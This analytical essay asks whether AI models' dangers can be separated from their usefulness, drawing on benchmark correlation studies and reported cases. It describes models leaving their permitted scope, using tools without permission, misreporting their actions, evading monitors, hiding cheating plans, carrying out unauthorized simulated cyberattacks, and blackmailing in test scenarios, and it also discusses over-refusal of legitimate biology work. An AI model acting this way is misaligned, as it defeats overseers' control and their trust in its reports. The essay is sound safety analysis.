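METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed the problems and reported them. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to evade its monitors. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

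The comparison with dioxin starts to fail here, because a chemist can measure dioxin in a sample of herbicide, but researchers have to infer a model's dispositions from its behavior. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since punishing a model for writing down a plan to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing the plan down. The developer would then lose a warning sign while the tendency to cheat remained.

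### Persistence

Some dispositions, such as persistence, are both useful and harmful. An agent that gives up at the first error message is no good for long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But an agent adapts to a mistake by trying another approach, and sometimes it tries one that its user has forbidden.

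OpenAI met this problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but was worse at staying within its permitted scope. It would carry on without asking the user, sometimes with outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable in describing what it had done.

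Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Jain said it is still hard to balance an agent's staying in scope against its pushing through obstacles.

Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles. Eighty are faults, such as a missing file or a crashed server, and 20 are limits that somebody set on purpose, such as a locked account. An agent that works around every obstacle gets past all 80 faults but violates all 20 limits, while one that always stops violates no limits but gets stuck at all 80 faults. An agent that can tell faults from limits 90 percent of the time gets past 72 faults and violates two limits. Its developer could make it more cautious, so that it violates only one limit but gets past only 60 faults. To improve both numbers, the developer has to improve the agent's judgment.

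The remaining errors matter more in longer jobs. If an agent respects each limit 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it violates at least one limit is about 5 percent in a short job with five limits. In a long job with 50 limits, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, even though the agent's disposition is the same.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that description, but the evidence on its predecessor is mixed.

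OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. If that is right, a developer can improve skill and restraint together. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Some of the improvement could therefore be the kind METR warned about, though OpenAI's other tests also point to better behavior.

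The UK institute's tests found the opposite. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cyber exercises GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation. Both results can be true, since ordinary coding offers fewer opportunities for unauthorized actions than a hacking exercise. Also, because the institute counted completed attacks, a more skilled model would have a higher rate even if it attempted no more attacks than Sol did.

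Better judgment would not have prevented all of this. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In the example of the 100 obstacles, such an agent would recognize the locked account as a limit and still go around it. Training would have to improve the model's judgment and also get the model to act on it.

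OpenAI seems to think it can remove the fault. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. OpenAI also went ahead with two other models from the 6.1 series, Sol in September and Terra in October.

Developers have to decide what the correct behavior is before they can reward it. In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now understand what people intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally. That would help with an agent that treats silence as permission. It also gives the model more to interpret, and OpenAI says its current models don't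 yet fully follow the new version.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on a model's good behavior during training, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases. Customers can protect themselves in a similar way through least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. But an agent needs some real access to finish a long job, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own restraint once the model is in use.

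## The argument that capability and danger coincide, premise by premise

OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra less inclined to give up, and the model also strayed outside its permitted scope more often. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview a better programmer, and it also became better at breaking into software. Cases like these suggest a general argument about AI models:

1. Inherently safer design removes a hazard while keeping the product's function.
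2. The function of a general-purpose model is to solve problems that nobody listed in advance.
3. Harmful tasks draw on the same abilities as beneficial ones.
4. Removing those abilities removes the function.

Therefore, nobody can design the hazard out of a general-purpose model without giving up the product.

The argument has a gap even if all the shared abilities are useful. A harmful project usually needs several abilities, and a developer can block it by removing any one that it can't do without. Suppose a project needs ten abilities and ordinary customers rely on nine of them. Removing the tenth would stop the project without affecting those customers, as long as the people running it can't get the missing ability from a library, a colleague or another company's model.

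Let D be the set of abilities the project needs, and V the set that customers would seriously miss. The hazard is inseparable only if all of D lies inside V, so a large overlap is not enough.

### Keeping the function or keeping the product

Chemical engineers sometimes serve the customer's purpose with a different product, as when water-based paint replaced solvent-based paint. The first question on Honeywell's checklist was whether the hazardous product was necessary. If "function" means the job the customer wants done, a company can replace the general-purpose model and still keep the function.

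A company can also keep the model and redesign what surrounds it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the study of disasters such as Bhopal to AI. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, which includes the model, the software around it, the people who run it and the incentives they face. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. They think the best remedy is a design without points of hazard, and that AI researchers pay too little attention to this.

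One of their examples is a US healthcare model that helped decide which high-risk patients received extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how sick the patient was. The US spends much less on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers needed to choose a better measure of sickness, and the same predictive skill could then have served patients more fairly. Making the model worse at prediction would not have helped Black patients.

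Redesigning the system can leave some dangers in place, however, because an email assistant that can't send messages may still run on a model that can write exploits for someone else.

### Would narrow models do?

Few customers need a model that can attempt every kind of problem. An accounting firm wants help with tax returns, letters and spreadsheets, and probably doesn't need a model that knows virology. If most customers need only a small part of what a general model can do, developers could sell them narrow models that lack many of the dangerous abilities. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would prevail economically even though agents have advantages.

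A narrow model's safety is also easier to assess, because somebody has to decide what the model is for, and testers can then check whether it has abilities the job doesn't require. But the customer gives up some flexibility. If the accounting firm later needs to understand a contract in Portuguese, it will have to buy another model or hire a translator.

The main objection is that general models may be better than specialized ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how, when large language models were new, training them to predict fairly unselected web text produced better results than specialized models on many language tasks. AlphaGo is evidence against the objection, since it played Go better than any human and could do nothing else.

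Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI considers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can't improve performance on one without improving the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and models improve at all of them because developers work on each one to meet customer demand.

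In a contingent world, a developer can leave out a dangerous ability by not working on it. That would not be enough in a deep world, where a narrow model that was excellent at its job would also have most of what it needed to be good at dangerous work.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI found what it considers slight evidence for the contingent one. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component, a kind of general ability, accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant, but it distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI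 thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent world.

Anthropic says, however, that Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits without explicit training in it, which suggests that abilities are not always independent. They may be fairly independent when the subjects are far apart, such as vision and programming, but not when they are as close as programming and hacking. If so, narrowing a model would remove only the hazards that are far from the customer's work.

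General models also cost less, since one training run can serve every customer. But if the method from the experiments with removable modules works at commercial scale, a developer could train once and still sell the accounting firm a version without virology.

Epoch AI observes that developers have so far mostly built models that try to do everything. The specialized exceptions it names, Cursor's Tab and OpenAI's Codex series, are both for programming, the field where ordinary work overlaps most with attack.

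A narrow model can also be dangerous by itself, like the drug company's toxicity predictor. RAND, a US research organization, warns that specialized biological AI tools meant for treating disease could help people develop biological weapons. Using such tools in complicated scientific work takes deep expertise, but RAND notes that agents based on language models may reduce the expertise needed by operating the tools for the user. Selling narrow tools separately therefore gives less protection when a general agent can combine them.

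### What the scores of many models show

Researchers have compared the test scores of many models to find out how closely dangerous and useful abilities are correlated. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) first took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, again using principal component analysis. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in results between the models.

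They then checked whether the models came in the same order on other tests. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The formula assumes no ties. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are nearly uncorrelated.

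Hazardous knowledge, as measured by the WMDP questions, correlated strongly with general capability (0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity). Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they treat ignorance of the subject as safer.

Those models are now old, but later comparisons suggest that hazardous knowledge behaves much like any other academic subject. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of ordinary benchmarks, and of 0.90 between each benchmark and Epoch's overall index of capability. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the index includes the benchmarks. Correlations also rise when the models span many years, as Epoch AI warns, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test.

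Newer studies also find that hazardous knowledge is still increasing. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemistry and biology, and found that hazardous knowledge rose within every model family. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes a similar rise in an index of biological tests, which range from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code that operates laboratory machines. Some newer models scored below older ones from the same family, which SecureBio attributes to safeguards that make the newer models refuse.

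*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

### Dispositions follow a different pattern

More capable models do not reliably behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models were to unsafe behavior in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and compared the results with ratings of general quality based on users' votes for the better answer. The correlation between those ratings and safe behavior was only about 0.10.

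*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured models' general knowledge with two standard tests and put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak information. Across 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse.

| Property | Correlation with general ability or knowledge |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge in three fields (Ren and colleagues) | 0.81 to 0.88 |
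| Safe behavior in four fields (*PropensityBench*) | about 0.10 |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (Ren and colleagues) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks (Wang and colleagues) | −0.44 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (Ren and colleagues) | −0.67 |

The figures come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. *PropensityBench* also correlated scores instead of ranks. But the first row differs greatly from the others. More capable models knew more about dangerous subjects but behaved about the same or worse.

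Small samples can easily mislead here. Wang and colleagues at first tested seven models, and those that were better at recognizing harmless records of agents' actions seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The correlation also depends on how safety is scored. On the test that uses records of agents' actions, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with a score that counts both harmful and harmless records, but at only 0.16 with a score that counts only harmless ones. Ai2, an AI research institute, found a similar mixture in a jailbreak test, where success on harmful prompts mostly reflected safety and success on harmless ones mostly reflected reasoning. A single "safety score" can therefore rise because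 a model has become more careful or more capable.

### Why a correlation can't show that a hazard is inseparable

Suppose five models have the following scores, and the developer of model E then removes most of its hazardous knowledge.

| Model | General score | Hazard score before | Hazard score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 70 |
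| E | 90 (89 after the change) | 80 | 30 |

Before the change, the two rankings are identical and ρ is 1. Afterwards, E still has the highest general score but the lowest hazard score. The squared differences in rank add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The developer of one model has eliminated the correlation while lowering that model's general score by one point. The original correlation could not have shown that this was possible, because nobody had yet tried to separate the two scores.

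Hazardous and general knowledge can rise together simply because both come from the same training. Developers train stronger models with more compute and usually more text, some of which covers virology. In the study by Ren and colleagues, hazardous knowledge correlated with training compute about as strongly as it did with capability, at 0.83 to 0.91.

Experiments that change a single model, such as by unlearning or data filtering, are better evidence about whether a model's dangers can be separated from its usefulness. Several removed much of a model's knowledge of a subject while largely preserving its general abilities.

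Hendrycks and Mazeika show the same thing with image classifiers. More accurate classifiers are generally also better at detecting inputs unlike anything in their training data, which is useful for safety. But researchers have found ways to improve this detection without making the classifiers much more accurate.

A high correlation does show that a developer who trains a stronger model and takes no special care should expect it to know more about dangerous subjects.

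A low correlation doesn't prove that two properties are separable. Companies train their models differently, and those differences can hide a trade-off within each model. So the near-zero correlation in *PropensityBench* is compatible with OpenAI's trouble making one agent both persistent and restrained.

### Rare knowledge and unusual skill

The case that useful and dangerous tasks require the same abilities is strongest when the test covers material that many people use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP as ranging from general chemical knowledge to purchasing and purification. The questions cover knowledge that is a prerequisite for misuse or related to it, and leave out whatever the test's creators thought too sensitive to publish.

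Models in the report answered between 58.6 and 78.2 percent of these questions correctly. A good chemistry student would presumably know many of the answers too. Part of the high correlation may come from how the creators chose the questions, because they left out the rarest and most dangerous knowledge, which ordinary users are also least likely to miss.

Other tests measure rarer knowledge. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real biological risk than WMDP, because it covers the practical know-how behind making animal viruses, while WMDP covers textbook knowledge. SecureBio reports that leading models now outperform human experts on its biological tests. A model without this know-how would be less useful to a virologist but not to an accountant.

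High scores can also exaggerate what a model could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a model can pass some tests based on genetic sequences by using simple statistics, such as sequence length.

Some harms require an ordinary skill at an unusually high level. Most programmers never write an exploit for a web browser, so an AI developer might try to limit a model's skill at the extreme level without reducing its everyday skill. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that this may be partly possible. But customers keep paying for models that program better, and general progress tends to raise the extreme level too.

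In biology, beginners as well as experts want better help from models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examines how much models help novices, which matters for both speeding up science and misuse. A model that gets better at guiding a student through an unfamiliar procedure may also get better at guiding someone who intends harm.

People can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless. Removing capabilities from a model therefore protects against the project only if the model loses an ability the project requires, not just its knowledge of the openly harmful part.

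### Who loses what

Developers can remove some abilities without destroying a model's usefulness. For example, a model trained without papers on dangerous biology can still attempt a wide range of other problems, and its developer has to list only what to exclude, not every problem the model should be able to attempt.

But nobody can fully count the uses that are lost if nobody has listed them. Researchers' tests of usefulness cover only the uses that somebody thought of. For years, the average loss from leaving virology out of a general-purpose model would be tiny, and the model might seem as good as any other. Then a new disease could appear, and doctors, officials and drug companies would all want help with it at once.

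Biologists already complain about restrictions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company blog post, says that models' refusals disrupt legitimate research. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who used leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 and said "my daily experience is one of frustration". His complaint is about refusals, which a developer can lift for a verified user more easily than it could restore knowledge it had removed from the model.

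Refusals also make a model less useful, so removing knowledge should be compared with refusal rather than with an unrestricted model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared models on eight safety tests. Models that refused more on two tests of harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. A developer that keeps the knowledge and relies on refusal may therefore frustrate many of the same biologists.

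The hazard also remains if a model's resistance fails. Jin and colleagues scored how well each model resisted a persistent attacker and, separately, how useful its answers were for causing harm when it complied. The more resistant models did not give less useful answers once they complied. Another AI model scored the answers more severely than human experts did, so the results are better for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

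Losing rare biological knowledge therefore affects a small group, and developers can partly make up for it. If a model lost the skill of finding flaws in code, everyone who uses it to write or repair software would be affected.

### All danger, or some grave dangers?

The strong version of the argument concludes that every danger of a general-purpose model is inseparable from its usefulness. A single counterexample refutes this. A summarizing assistant doesn't need permission to send email, so withholding that permission removes a danger without making the assistant worse at summarizing.

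Somebody could reply that a permission is not part of the model, and that a model without virology is less capable and so a different product. But if removing any ability creates a different product, the conclusion is true but trivial, because it means only that a model can't both have an ability and lack it. That leaves open whether anybody would miss the ability, which is the question that matters to a developer.

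The weaker conclusion is that some grave dangers cannot at present be separated from AI's usefulness. A single case would establish this, if every ability the harmful project requires is one that customers would seriously miss. Attacks on small, poorly maintained networks are a strong candidate, because an intruder there can get far with programming, persistence and knowledge of common weaknesses, all of which defenders also need.

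"At present" is an important qualification. It would be strong evidence against the weaker conclusion if a model matched the best at programming and repair but remained poor at attacking networks, even after determined retraining. Opus 5 provides some of this evidence for browser exploits but not for simple networks. Developers may get further if abilities turn out to be mostly independent, but perhaps not if one deep ability lies behind them all.

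Making models weaker across the board can reduce some dangers but increase others. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, although it can also act more destructively or serve a malicious user better. A weaker coding agent is less useful to an intruder but more likely to delete its owner's files by mistake.
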